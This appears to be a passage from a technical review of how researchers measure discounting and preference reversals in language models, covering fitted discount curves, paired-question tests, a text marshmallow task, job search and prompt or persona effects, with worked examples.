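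Ross and colleagues followed the procedure of a 1991 experiment by Rachlin, Raineri and Cross, and fitted the hyperbola 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay, to the immediate equivalents of these three models. All three discounted more steeply than the people in the 1991 experiment. Goli and Singh had used the same version of GPT-4, so that model was more impatient than people on two quite different sets of questions.

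They did not compare the hyperbola with other curves, so the fitted k measures how steeply a model discounts but does not show the shape of its discount curve. Every choice also included an immediate payment, so a high k could reflect present bias, steady impatience or both.

### Hyperbolic curves in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues compared two shapes of discount curve. They gave models a choice between 1,000 dollars now and 0.5 to 30 times that amount in 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a logistic curve to the answers to find the later amount at which the model was indifferent. If a model is indifferent between 1,000 dollars now and 2,500 in two years, that delay has a weight of 1,000/2,500, or 0.4. The weights for all the delays make up an empirical discount curve.

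A hyperbola fitted the discount curve of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, while an exponential fitted it poorly. In larger models, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential fitted worse. If small models differed only in giving noisier answers, both fits should have improved with size, so this pattern suggests that larger models' curves are steeper at first and flatter later than an exponential.

The trend describes only models with a consistent discount curve, because Mazeika and colleagues left the others out of the main analysis. The largest multiple, 30, also limits what the questions can measure. Over five years, it corresponds to a yearly rate of about 97%. An exponential discounter with a higher rate would take the 1,000 dollars at every multiple offered for that delay, so the researchers could estimate its indifference point only by extrapolation.

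The hyperbolic shape alone does not show that larger models "place considerable weight on future value", as Mazeika and colleagues infer. A hyperbola with k = 0.2 per month gives a reward five years away a weight of 0.08, while an exponential curve that falls 1% a month gives it 0.55. A hyperbolic discounter values the very distant future more than an exponential one that matches it over short delays, but the absolute weight it places on the future depends on k.

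### Why a hyperbolic fit is not a reversal

A model whose answers fit a hyperbola has not necessarily reversed a preference. Testing for a reversal requires varying the delay before the earlier payment, but Mazeika and colleagues always made that payment available immediately.

Different choice rules can give identical answers when the earlier payment is always immediate. A model that ignores the date of the earlier payment and divides the later one by 1 + 0.1g, where g is the gap in months, would trace a perfect hyperbola with k = 0.1, just as a true hyperbolic discounter with the same k would. The two differ when both payments are in the future.

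| Choice | Hyperbolic discounter, k = 0.1 per month | Model that looks only at the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 now or 1,300 in 6 months | 1,000 (worth 1,000 against 813) | 1,000 (1,000 against 813) |
| 1,000 in 24 months or 1,300 in 30 months | 1,300 (worth 325 against 294) | 1,000 (1,000 against 813) |

The model whose choices depend only on the time between the two rewards is a subadditive discounter, and it never reverses its choice when both rewards are delayed equally. The possibility of subadditive discounting also complicates Thaler's results with people.

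A quasi-hyperbolic discounter could also be misclassified as hyperbolic. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99 per month, its weights after 1, 12 and 60 months are 0.69, 0.62 and 0.38. The best-fitting hyperbola differs from these weights by 0.13 on average and the best-fitting exponential by 0.17, so a comparison of the two fits would favour the hyperbola. But this discounter and a hyperbolic one change their choices at different front-end delays.

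If a model chose differently in the two rows of the table, that would be only a static reversal, because each question is asked separately, with no earlier plan and no time passing. A static reversal doesn't necessarily predict a dynamic one when the system's choice rule is unknown. The next section covers the paired questions needed to test for reversals.

### Choice surfaces in 2026

More recently, researchers have questioned whether many models have a discount curve at all. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, some of which can "think", or write out reasoning before they answer.

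Instead of assuming a discount function, Tak and colleagues fitted a surface,

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b_d × d + b_p × r),

where d is the gap between the payments, r is the premium (how much larger the later payment is, as a share of the earlier one) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. A discounter of any kind should choose the later payment less often as the gap grows and more often as the premium grows. The premium that makes it indifferent should therefore rise with the gap. For an exponential discounter with a yearly rate of 25%, that premium is about 2% for 30 days and 12% for 180 days.

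Most of the models did not follow this pattern. For Qwen3-4B, the main model in the study, the indifference line sloped downwards, as though a longer wait required less compensation. The clear exception was the larger Qwen3-8B, whose choices implied higher premiums for longer waits with or without thinking. Turning thinking on still shifted its indifference lines, so the two modes imply different discount rates.

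A model can evidently make coherent choices about risk but not about time, so general incompetence does not explain the failures. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B chose between gambles and sure payments almost exactly by expected value. Across the models, thinking also improved compliance with basic axioms of rational choice, such as not preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-8B 100 dollars today or 105 tomorrow, with "Indifferent" as a permitted answer. In its reasoning trace, the model calculated that 100 dollars would realistically earn about 5 cents in a day, which makes the 105 dollars better. It then noted that the question gave no interest rate, went back and forth, and answered "Indifferent". Taken at face value, this answer implies a discount rate of 5% a day, which compounds to a factor of more than 50 million over a year. The trace seems to reflect uncertainty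 about what the question was asking rather than such a high discount rate.

Part of the design also makes discounting hard to detect. Half of the study's question types offered choices such as 6 dollars or 7 dollars, with the larger amount coming two to six weeks later. Even the least generous of these offers, one-sixth more after six weeks, amounts to a return of about 280% a year, so a person with a yearly discount rate of 25%, or even GPT-4 as Goli and Singh measured it, should wait every time. The other half, which included offers such as 80 dollars today or 85 after a delay of up to six months, gives more information about moderate rates.

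In some of these pairs, the earlier option was two or four weeks away. The fitted surface depends only on the time between the two options, so it combines these pairs with those whose earlier option was available today and cannot separate present bias from ordinary impatience.

Tak and colleagues also tried to induce sadness, which makes people more impatient about money. They either prompted the model to act sad or added a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations associated with sad text. Neither method consistently restored the basic pattern in which a higher premium per day makes waiting more attractive. Qwen3-4B and the thinking version of Olmo 3 often showed weaker or more irregular trends than the Llama models. If a model does not trade off time and money in an orderly way to begin with, a shift under steering is hard to interpret as a change in patience.

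### The price of an hour

Some studies of "time preference" measure how much money a model requires to accept a wait, rather than a discount rate. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026), He, Goethals and colleagues asked five models to assist a user who had just arrived at an appointment. The model had to accept or refuse a 60-minute wait on the user's behalf in exchange for a partial refund. The researchers varied the refund from 1 to 25 dollars in 49 steps and the user's country across 193 states. They then fitted a logistic curve to find the refund at which each model switched from "No" to "Yes", a method they took from *Cash or Comfort?* (2026) by Cedro and colleagues.

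The result is a price for an hour of someone's time, which is not enough to calculate a discount rate because the model never compares payments at two different dates. The price also tracked income more closely than patience. A country's mean income explained more than 80% of the variation in price for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. A national patience score from surveys of people explained less than 30% for every model.

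The models disagreed widely. Averaged over three wordings of the prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted about 7 dollars for a user in Europe and 2 for one in Africa, while Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted about 21 and 13. Only two of the five models gave fairly stable prices across the wordings. Mistral Large 3, one of the other three, required at least 25 dollars, the top of the range, for users in all 193 countries under one paraphrase.

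The number and spacing of the offers also affected the prices models gave, even when the range stayed at 1 to 25 dollars. In a pilot, He and colleagues varied both. Across these versions, Mistral Large 3's price for a user in Afghanistan ranged from 12.30 dollars to more than 25, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's price for a user in Switzerland stayed between 8.50 and 10 dollars.

He and colleagues also list recent studies that do use discounting questions, including Suh and Atlas's *Time and risk preferences among generative AI systems* (2026) and Fish and colleagues' *EconEvals* (2026). Another is Liu and colleagues' *Large language models assume people are more rational than we really are* (2025), whose title is relevant to any comparison with human subjects.

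### Why the published rates disagree

The 2023 and 2024 studies found that models were far more impatient than people, while some 2026 models were far more patient on the Kirby questionnaire, a standard set of choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. Some of that change may be real, but the studies differ in so many other ways that their discount rates cannot be compared directly.

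| Study | Earlier option | Delay or gap | What the researchers fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh | 1,000 tokens in a month | 1 to 36 months | exponential yearly rate |
| Ross and colleagues | 0 to 1,000 dollars now | 1 month to 50 years | hyperbolic k |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 1,000 dollars now | 1 to 60 months | hyperbolic and exponential curves |
| Tak and colleagues | 6 to 80 dollars, today or in 2 or 4 weeks | 1 to 26 weeks | choice surface without a discount function |
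| He and colleagues | an appointment now | 60 minutes | price of the wait |

The length of the delays can change the measured discount rate even if the chooser stays the same. For example, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.1 per month has a yearly rate, compounded once a year, of about 214% for a reward one month away, 120% for a reward one year away, and 48% for a reward five years away.

| Delay | Amount worth 1,000 dollars now | Yearly rate |
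|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,100 | 214% |
| 1 year | 2,200 | 120% |
| 3 years | 4,600 | 66% |
| 50 years | 61,000 | 9% |

This chooser would appear very impatient in an experiment with delays of a few weeks, but its measured discount rate would be close to a bank's interest rate if the delays were decades long.

Discount rates also differ with the units used to report them. The reply of Thaler's median subject over three months gives a yearly rate of 277% with continuous compounding and 1,500% with annual compounding, and the matching hyperbola has k = 4 per year. The currency of the reward may also matter. GPT-4's estimates for dollars and kroner were lower than its pooled estimates for tokens, though the comparison mixes languages.

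Whether a language model has a measurable discount rate depends partly on its generation. GPT-4 responded to interest and passed the competence test of Ross and colleagues, but GPT-3.5 did neither. Newer models are not always better, since the small open models in the 2026 study gave less orderly answers than GPT-4 did in 2023. Averages across models therefore mix discount rates with answers that reflect no trade-off.

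Step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4's discount rate by about a third, and it could lower a newer model's rate much further. The Qwen3-8B trace began by comparing the offer with what the money would earn in a bank. A model that finished this calculation would accept any offer above the market interest rate, perhaps 5% a year, and would look far more patient than people. Its answers would be patient because it treated the question as a finance exercise, in which the correct answer does not depend on anyone's patience.

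The order of options and the role given to the model can also shift the estimate. Goli and Singh had the model act as a "survey participant" paid in tokens, Mazeika and colleagues asked which state of the world it would prefer, and He and colleagues had it act as an assistant deciding for someone else. An assistant may reasonably consider the user's interests or income, whereas a survey participant would rely on its own supposed tastes.

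Human discount rates, the benchmark for models, also vary by study and delay. Goli and Singh compared GPT-4 with studies that all reported yearly rates below 100%. Thaler's subjects had rates above 100% for waits of three months and one year, and below 100% for three years. A model with a constant yearly rate of 100% would be more patient than Thaler's subjects about money due in three months and less patient about money due in three years.

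## Direct tests for reversals in language models

The most direct test for a preference reversal presents the same trade-off twice, once with the smaller reward available now and once with both rewards delayed by the same amount. Two sets of psychological tests from 2024 include such question pairs, although developers have since replaced most of the models tested. More recently, researchers have let models choose at each of many steps whether to take a reward or wait, which is closer to how a person abandons a plan.

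### Paired questions in two 2024 test sets

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 language models for 30 cognitive biases, including hyperbolic discounting. In one version of the hyperbolic discounting test, the model chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one after a delay. In the other, a much longer wait came before both rewards.

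Every question put the model in the role of a manager. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 200 management scenarios and filled in the details of five test cases for each, which gave 1,000 question pairs per bias. The models saw the two versions in each pair in separate conversations, could reason before choosing, and answered on a seven-point scale. The researchers reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests.

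For most of the biases, the score is

(a₁ − a₂)/max(a₁, a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the answers to the two versions, with the sign adjusted for the order of the options. A positive score means that the model leaned further towards the larger, later reward when both rewards were distant. Random answers scored zero on average.

| Score for hyperbolic discounting | Models |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | Phi-3.5 |
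| 0.35 to 0.42 | Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemma 2 9B |
| 0.22 to 0.29 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, WizardLM-2 7B, Claude 3 Haiku, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, Mistral Large |
| 0.11 to 0.18 | Gemma 2 27B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 3B, Yi-Large, Llama 3.1 8B |
| 0.00 to 0.03 | GPT-4o mini, WizardLM-2 8x22B, Llama 3.2 1B |

No model had a negative score, and the average was 0.24, so the shift went in the direction that present bias would produce. But a positive score doesn't require a change of choice. If 7 on the scale means a strong preference for the sooner reward, 4 means indifference and 1 means a strong preference for the later reward, a model's rating can shift without crossing 4.

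| Answer when the smaller reward is immediate | Answer when both are distant | Score | Preferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 0.29 | sooner both times |
| 5 | 3 | 0.40 | changes from sooner to later |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | later both times |

A model that preferred the later reward in both versions could score higher than one that reversed. A single step from 4 to 3 would give about 0.24, so an average of 0.24 could come from many small shifts in preference strength or from a few complete switches. The management setting adds another complication, because a manager may need a reward now for reasons that won't apply in several years.

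The second set of tests is *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), which put 35 language models through seven experiments from cognitive psychology. Its questions about delayed money come from an international survey of people. Most offer a choice between 500 or 5,000 dollars now and a larger sum in 12 months, or a similar choice about paying money. Four others test for specific anomalies. The one for present bias offers 500 dollars in 12 months or, in the printed example, 600 dollars in 24 months, which adds a year to both dates in the standard choice.

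Coda-Forno and colleagues combined each model's answers into one score, from 0 if it always waits to 19 if it always takes the earlier payment. Taking the 500 dollars in the present-bias question adds a point. A model that takes 500 dollars now but waits for 600 when both payments are a year further off shows the textbook static reversal, but it scores lower than a model that takes the earlier payment both times. The total therefore measures impatience and can't reveal present bias.

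By this measure, Google's text-bison and Meta's Llama 2 70B were short-sighted. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, Anthropic's Claude models and the chat version of Llama 2 70B were much more patient, and GPT-4's patience was close to the average person's. The two Llama models share a base, so the difference between them probably comes from the extra training that made one a chat assistant.

Even with separate scores, the present-bias question would miss most hyperbolic discounters. When the choice is between $500 now and $600 in a year, a hyperbolic agent takes the $500 only if k is above 0.0167 per month. When both payments are delayed by another year, it waits for the $600 only if k is below 0.0208. It therefore switches only if k falls in the narrow range between these values. The question works better for quasi-hyperbolic discounters. If δ takes 5% off a reward's value per year, any β below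 about 0.88 produces a switch.

### What two separate prompts can reveal

A paired test measures stationarity, not time consistency, because no time passes between the two prompts. How much this difference matters for a language model depends on how people use the model.

A model with fixed weights will give the same distribution of answers to an identical prompt next year as today. This makes it time invariant, so by Halevy's proposition any failure of stationarity is also a failure of time consistency. During a long task, however, the model's prompt contains the date, the user's messages, the results of its own actions and perhaps a statement that it intends to wait. Any of these could change its answer, and the model may wait simply because it can read that statement. A test for a dynamic reversal therefore has to keep the transcript from the plan to the choice in the model's prompt.

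Because models sample their answers, a single pair of answers is almost no evidence of a reversal. A model that picks each payment half the time, whatever the delays, will show the classic reversal in a quarter of question pairs and the opposite switch in another quarter. A test therefore has to show that the probability of choosing the later payment changes by more than the noise. If a model chooses it in 40 of 100 trials when the earlier payment is immediate and in 55 of 100 when both are distant, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the 15-point gap is just over two standard errors. With 20 trials per question, the standard error would be about 16 points, and the same gap could easily be noise.

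Both 2024 studies set the sampling temperature to zero, so the models gave their most probable answer nearly every time. This removes visible noise but also hides the probabilities. A drop in an answer's probability from 51% to 49% looks like a complete switch, while a drop from 95% to 55% looks like no change. Malberg and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over 1,000 varied pairs, but CogBench used a single run per model.

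A real shift in probabilities can also come from a model with no present bias. Suppose an agent discounts exponentially, by 25% a year, so that 600 dollars in a year is worth 450 now, and suppose its choices depend on the difference between the two values:

P(later) = 1/(1 + e^((V_sooner − V_later)/50)).

Suppose an exponential agent's choices are noisy, and the noise depends on the difference between the two discounted values. If it can have 500 dollars now or 600 in a year, it chooses the later payment 27% of the time. If both payments are moved five years further away, their values shrink to about 119 and 107 dollars, a difference of only 12 dollars, and the agent chooses the later payment 44% of the time. The probability moves towards one half as the difference shrinks, but it never crosses one half. A stronger sign of a reversal is that a model usually takes the earlier payment when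 it is immediate and usually waits when both payments are delayed. Goli and Singh used a noise rule that depends on the ratio of the values, and under that rule the added delay wouldn't change an exponential agent's probabilities.

Researchers can estimate β from the same kind of pair by finding the amounts at which a model is indifferent. Suppose it treats $500 now as equal to $650 in a year, and $500 in one year as equal to $550 in two. The second equivalence gives a yearly δ of 500/550, or 0.91, because β cancels out. The first gives βδ = 500/650, or 0.77. Dividing βδ by δ gives β = 0.85. For a hyperbolic discounter, the result would depend on how far the second pair lies in the future.

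The 27 questions in the Kirby questionnaire have no front-end delay, so the answers can be used to estimate k but not β. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a k of 0.0016 per day for each of Qwen3-8B, a Gemini model and a Claude model, and 0.013 for a group of people. The three models probably have identical values because such a short questionnaire can only place k in one of a few broad ranges.

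These values help with the design of a better test. A model that discounted hyperbolically with k = 0.0016 would take 500 dollars now over 600 in a year. With the same one-year gap between payments, it would choose the 600 only once the earlier payment was about 1,200 days away. A front-end delay of one year, as in CogBench, would miss this reversal. The mixture of short delays in *Sparks of Rationality* would detect reversals only in much more impatient models or quasi-hyperbolic ones.

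### Twenty steps and a marshmallow

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) puts steps between a plan and its completion by adapting the marshmallow test, in which the psychologist Walter Mischel and colleagues left young children alone with a treat and promised a larger reward for waiting. The text version has 20 steps. At each step, the prompt gives the number of minutes that have passed, and the model answers that it will wait or that it will eat the marshmallow. Eating earns 1 point and ends the run, and waiting to the end earns 2 points.

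The researchers varied four features of the prompt:

- The agent was alone, or it saw what other agents had done.
- It played a child, an adult or an older person, or had no age.
- It craved sweets, liked them or was neutral, or had no stated attitude.
- The prompt either required it to put questions to itself before answering or merely allowed it to.

This gives 64 combinations for each of eight models: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-3.1, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. The models produced 84,540 runs in total.

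The survival curve, which shows the share of agents still waiting after each step, fell by 6.2 percentage points at the first step and then declined slowly. About 82% of agents waited to the end. Bogdanov and colleagues report that 17.6% of agents ate overall, but the 14,025 early endings they count make up 16.6% of the runs. The higher figure may be an average over experimental conditions.

The shape of the curve differed between models. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly flat curves, and GPT-4o mini produced only 15 of the 13,780 early endings that the researchers classified. Gemini and DeepSeek produced more than half of them, mostly near the start. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral had an early drop and another between minutes 14 and 19.

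To separate the effects of the four features, the researchers estimated how each one changed the odds that an agent still waiting would eat at the next step. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. If 1% of agents playing adults ate at some step, a ratio of 8.65 would mean that about 8% of those playing children ate. The table's last column comes from a companion study, *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), which ran 19,200 agents in groups of six, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

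| Comparison | Odds ratio, eight models | Odds ratio, Gemini only |
|---|---|---|
| Child instead of adult | 8.65 | 66.3 |
| Older person instead of adult | 5.60 | 7.55 |
| Likes sweets instead of craving them | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Neutral about sweets instead of craving them | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| No stated attitude instead of craving | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Alone instead of seeing other agents | 0.99 | 0.78 |
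| Self-questioning required instead of optional | 1.10 | 1.42 |

The companion study doesn't seem to be an independent replication, because the larger study probably includes the same Gemini runs. Both studies had 15 invalid runs. The companion study had 4,619 agents that ate, and the larger study classified 4,545 early endings for Gemini after dropping the unclear ones.

Seeing other agents made Gemini more likely to eat but had no detectable effect across the eight models. If the larger set includes the Gemini runs, seeing others presumably made some of the remaining models less likely to eat. Seeing others did change agents' explanations. About 5% of the agents that ate with others present cited what others had done, and none of the lone agents did.

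Requiring agents to question themselves did not help them wait. In the companion study, 74.1% of agents required to question themselves lasted to the end, compared with 77.6% of those that could choose whether to. Manakina and colleagues suggest that the questions draw attention to the temptation. The extra text may instead give the model more chances to generate reasons for eating.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report that agents whose final reasoning contained more words such as "because" and "however" contradicted themselves more often. The rate was 0.43% in the quarter with the fewest such words and 1.89% in the quarter with the most. The correlation was only 0.04, and the analysis covered only agents that ate, so this is weak evidence about whether reasoning makes an agent more or less consistent.

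### Impatience, role-play or drift

With n steps left, an agent with a stable discount function d compares 1 now with 2 × d(n). At the start, an exponential agent waits if γ is above 0.966 per step, and a hyperbolic agent waits if k is below 0.05. At every later step the larger reward is closer and the smaller one is still immediate, so waiting becomes more attractive. An agent that waits at the first step should therefore wait to the end, whether its discount function is exponential, hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic.

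In the marshmallow task the temptation is strongest on the first step, whereas in the corridor with a fork the smaller reward started far away and came within reach. Claiming the marshmallow on the first step can express impatience, but it can't be a reversal, since the agent has made no earlier choice. Claiming it at step 10 does abandon a plan, because an agent that discounts has no reason to decline the marshmallow at step 5 unless it means to wait for two. But present bias can't explain that change of mind.

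Only about a third of the agents that ate did so at the first step (6.2 of 17.6 percentage points). Random sampling could explain some of the later eating. A noisy discounter might eat at any step, but should do so less and less often as the end approaches. The second drop for Llama and Devstral shows the opposite pattern.

| Explanation | When agents should eat | What should change the rate |
|---|---|---|
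| Stable discounting | at the first step, or with falling frequency if choices are noisy | the number of steps and the size of the larger reward |
| Role-play | when the character would | the persona |
| Drift in a long conversation | more often as the transcript grows | the length and content of the transcript |

The evidence is strongest for role-play. Agents waited to the end in nearly every run when the researchers removed both the age and the attitude to sweets. The agents' reasons also fit their roles. Among those that ate, 53.8% of the explanations from agents playing children were about impulse or craving, while 63.8% of those from agents playing older people weighed costs and benefits. A model told to play a child who craves sweets is arguably following its instructions when it eats the marshmallow.

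Drift may explain the late claims. In the last six minutes, fatigue accounted for 19.7% of explanations and impulse for 16.0%, down from 42.6% in the first six. Bogdanov and colleagues doubt that the models were using up any resource. They think the models more likely learned how people describe self-control, and add that a long wait makes talk of tiredness more plausible. Each "minute" in the task is only another line of text, so nothing about waiting would tire the model.

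The studies can't measure discounting directly because they kept the rewards at 1 and 2 and the delay at 20 steps. Varying both would be simple. An exponential agent with γ = 0.95 should eat immediately when the delay is 20 steps (the later reward is worth 2 × 0.95²⁰ = 0.72, less than the immediate 1) but wait when it is 10 steps (1.20). If a model's rate of eating stayed the same across such changes, discounting could not explain its choices.

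### Discount factors from a job search

Job search gives another sequence of choices between taking something now and waiting. In the economist John McCall's standard model, an unemployed worker receives one wage offer per period. The worker can accept it and earn that wage from then on, or reject it, collect a benefit c and see another offer next period. A patient worker holds out for longer. With exponential discounting, the best policy is to accept any offer above a cutoff R, the reservation wage, which satisfies

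R = (1 − γ)c + γE[max(w, R)],

where w is the next offer. The right-hand side is what the worker gets on average by rejecting, expressed as a constant wage.

An observer who knows the range of offers and sees the cutoff can solve the equation for γ. If offers are equally likely anywhere between 0 and 100 and there is no unemployment benefit, E[max(w, R)] is 50 + R²/200. A worker who accepts anything above 50 then has γ = 50/62.5 = 0.8, and one who accepts only offers above 80 has γ = 80/82, or about 0.976.

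Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in the US Federal Reserve Board staff paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, used a job-search task based on this model to infer language models' discount factors from their decisions to accept or reject offers. They had first tested the models on simple games about dividing money, where most preferred equal shares. The job-search answers were "less consistently rationalizable", meaning that stable preferences that explained them were harder to find, and the preferences that did emerge were more fragile.

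A model that accepts a wage of 60 but rejects 70 in the same situation has no reservation wage, so no discount factor γ fits both decisions. A researcher can still fit the γ that explains the most decisions, but it would summarize inconsistent answers.

Even perfectly consistent answers would provide little evidence about present bias. Take a naive quasi-hyperbolic worker with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.976, who expects to accept only offers of at least 80 in future. This worker's cutoff today is about 79, because β applies to all future rewards, which make up most of the reward from accepting and nearly all of the reward from rejecting. A researcher who assumed exponential discounting would estimate γ at about 0.973 and see no sign of present bias. The search problem is also the same every period, so the cutoff never moves and the worker never visibly reverses.

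### When a change of choice proves inconsistency

An agent that plans to wait for a larger reward but later takes a smaller one may still be time-consistent if it could have learned something, or its tastes could have changed, in between. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that, with two options, revised choices rule out a time-consistent agent only if it abandons its plan every time, whatever it learns.

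Let X be the value of waiting minus the value of claiming, as the agent judges it when the time comes to choose. At the start X is unknown, and a time-consistent agent plans to wait if the average of X is positive. Suppose the agent later claims with probability p. We can infer that X is negative when it claims, but not by how much, and nothing limits how large X is when it waits. If X is −1 when the agent claims and more than p/(1 − p) when it waits, the average is positive and planning to wait was sensible.

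If p = 0.9, waiting would have to be worth more than 9 in the remaining tenth of cases. An agent that planned to wait and then claimed nine times out of ten could therefore be time consistent, though somewhat unusual. If p = 1, X is always negative, so its average is negative too, and no time-consistent agent would have planned to wait.

Information of this kind could easily arise in the marshmallow task. Suppose an agent initially believes there is a 60% chance that the second marshmallow will really arrive. Ignoring delay, waiting is worth 1.2 marshmallows, compared with 1 for eating now. If the agent then sees several others eat and infers that they distrust the promise, its belief might fall to 40%. Waiting is now worth 0.8, so it eats. Its choice changed because its beliefs changed, and its time preference played no part. An agent on a longer task learns constantly from error messages,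 search results and replies, so a change of plan there is weak evidence of present bias.

Experimenters have an advantage with language models because they control everything the model reads. An agent alone in the marshmallow task learns nothing new between steps except that another minute has passed, which it could foresee, so outside news can't explain why it stops waiting. Its own reasoning can, because the text it writes at one step becomes part of what it reads at the next, and random sampling makes that text different in every run. Under the theorem, such changes count the same as changes in a person's tastes. Most agents waited to the end, so the frequency of stopping in the marshmallow results can't by itself prove time inconsistency.

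A more powerful test would measure how strongly the agent prefers each option. Before the first step, the experimenter finds the smallest payment, due on a fixed later date, that would persuade the agent to give up waiting. At a later step, they repeat the measurement in many runs that continue from the same transcript. If the agent is time consistent and values the payment in proportion to its size, the first payment should equal the average of the later ones, because it already accounts for everything the agent might learn.

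For instance, an agent might ask for 0.3 to claim at the start. Later, it might ask for 0.8 in 60 runs out of 100 and be willing to pay 0.45 to claim in the other 40. The average is still 0.3, so the agent is consistent even though it would claim in 40% of runs. If the average fell to 0.1, either the agent's preferences shifted towards the immediate reward or it misjudged at the start how often bad news would come. To tell which, the experimenter can ask the agent in advance how often it expects to claim and compare the answer with how often it does.

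## How the measured preference moves with wording, persona and internal steering

A language model can answer one prompt patiently and another impatiently, even when the payments and dates are the same. GPT-4's discount rate depended on the language of the question and on whether the model reasoned step by step. In a marshmallow test, agents playing a child ate the marshmallow sooner. Some researchers have tried to change a model's choices by changing the prompt or altering the model's activations.

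### Instructions to think about the future

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a prompt can move the choices of 12 models, two each from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Google and Alibaba. Each model saw eight questions offering a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and an earlier payment in one week, which fell by a cent per question from 20 cents to 13. The model replied with the number of the first question at which it would wait, and the researchers converted that number into a discount factor for the three extra weeks.

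The prompt gave one of twelve contexts before the questions. Two told the model to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Others told it to be an AI, a human, a man, a woman, a finance minister, a resident of Iran, the USA or Europe, or a person living through a national disaster.

Their measure, the manipulability of time orientation, is the average discount factor under the future-oriented instruction minus the average under the present-oriented one. The largest possible difference was 0.33, from 0.62 to 0.95. Of the twelve models, only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini came close to it. Some models, including GPT-4o, discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma 3 gave the same answer in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B's answers varied widely.

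The answer format may have favoured DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, which both reason before they answer. The prompt asked for only a number, so the other models could not first work out what a future-oriented person would choose.

The questions also cover an unusual range of discount rates. Waiting three weeks to turn 19 cents into 20 earns about 143% a year, so anyone with a positive yearly discount rate below that should start waiting at question 2. Someone who still prefers 14 cents now to 20 in three weeks has a yearly rate of nearly 50,000%. A high score therefore means that a model can move from ordinary patience to extreme impatience on request, so the test mainly measures how well it follows instructions.

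The two responsive models also became more patient as finance ministers and less patient in the disaster scenario. When told to act as an AI, they answered much as they did when told to be future-oriented. Other identities changed their answers only slightly, and no model's answers depended on where the person lived. He and colleagues found large differences between countries, but they measured the price of an hour's wait, which tends to rise with income.

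Mazyaki and colleagues then asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek, which had switched at question 7, first gave a reason in the first person. When asked how it knew, it replied that its answer came from "a model of common human decision-making". It mentioned research on hyperbolic discounting and claimed that many people start to wait for about 30% more money, although 20 cents is 43% more than 14. In another run it switched at question 5 and defended both answers as plausible for a human. The model generated these explanations after answering, so they may not describe how it chose its answers.

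### Larger sums, losses and explicit zeros

Wording can also change choices without telling the model what to prefer. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports that models show three effects known from research on people:

- **Magnitude effect:** people are more patient when the sums are larger.
- **Sign effect:** people usually discount gains more steeply than losses.
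- **Hidden-zero effect:** people become more patient when the options spell out the zeros, as in "5 dollars today and 0 in a month, or 0 today and 6 dollars in a month".

The models did not show a fourth human effect, the decimal effect, in which people wait more readily for amounts such as $25.12 than for round ones. They also discounted exponentially, whereas Mazeika and colleagues found that hyperbolic discounting fitted GPT-4o and other large models better. Both results may be right for the models and questions used.

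The magnitude effect can cause preference reversals, because an exponential agent is guaranteed to be consistent only if it uses the same γ for every amount. Suppose a model discounts 100 dollars with γ = 0.8 per month and 150 dollars with γ = 0.9, and the 150 arrives six months after the 100. If the 100 is available now, the 150 is worth 150 × 0.9⁶, or about 80 dollars, so the model takes the 100. If both are three months further away, the 100 is worth 51 dollars and the 150 is worth 58, so it waits. The choice changes when the earlier payment is about two months away, though neither discount curve is hyperbolic. An experimenter who found such a switch would need to test several payment sizes before concluding that the model discounts hyperbolically.

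The researchers explain the framing effects by how models represent words. A model turns each word into a vector, called an embedding, and words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. Large sums of money had embeddings closer to words about delay and the future, and the researchers suggest this biases the model towards the later option. The evidence is a correlation, so to show that the representation causes the choice, a researcher would have to change the representation and see whether the choice changes.

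### A persona and a chain of reasoning

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* combines experiments on prompts with experiments on a model's internals. In the prompt experiments, the researchers gave the Kirby questionnaire to two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with and without the persona of a heroin user. They chose this persona because a 1999 study had found that heroin-dependent patients discount about twice as steeply as other people (k = 0.025 per day compared with 0.013).

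The heroin-user persona multiplied k by about 1.6 in each model, from 0.0025 to 0.0041 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.0016 to 0.0025 for Qwen3-8B. The relative difference between the two groups of people was similar, but every value for the models was below 0.005, so the models playing heroin users still looked more patient than the people without an addiction. The questionnaire's estimates are so coarse that a few changed answers could account for the increase.

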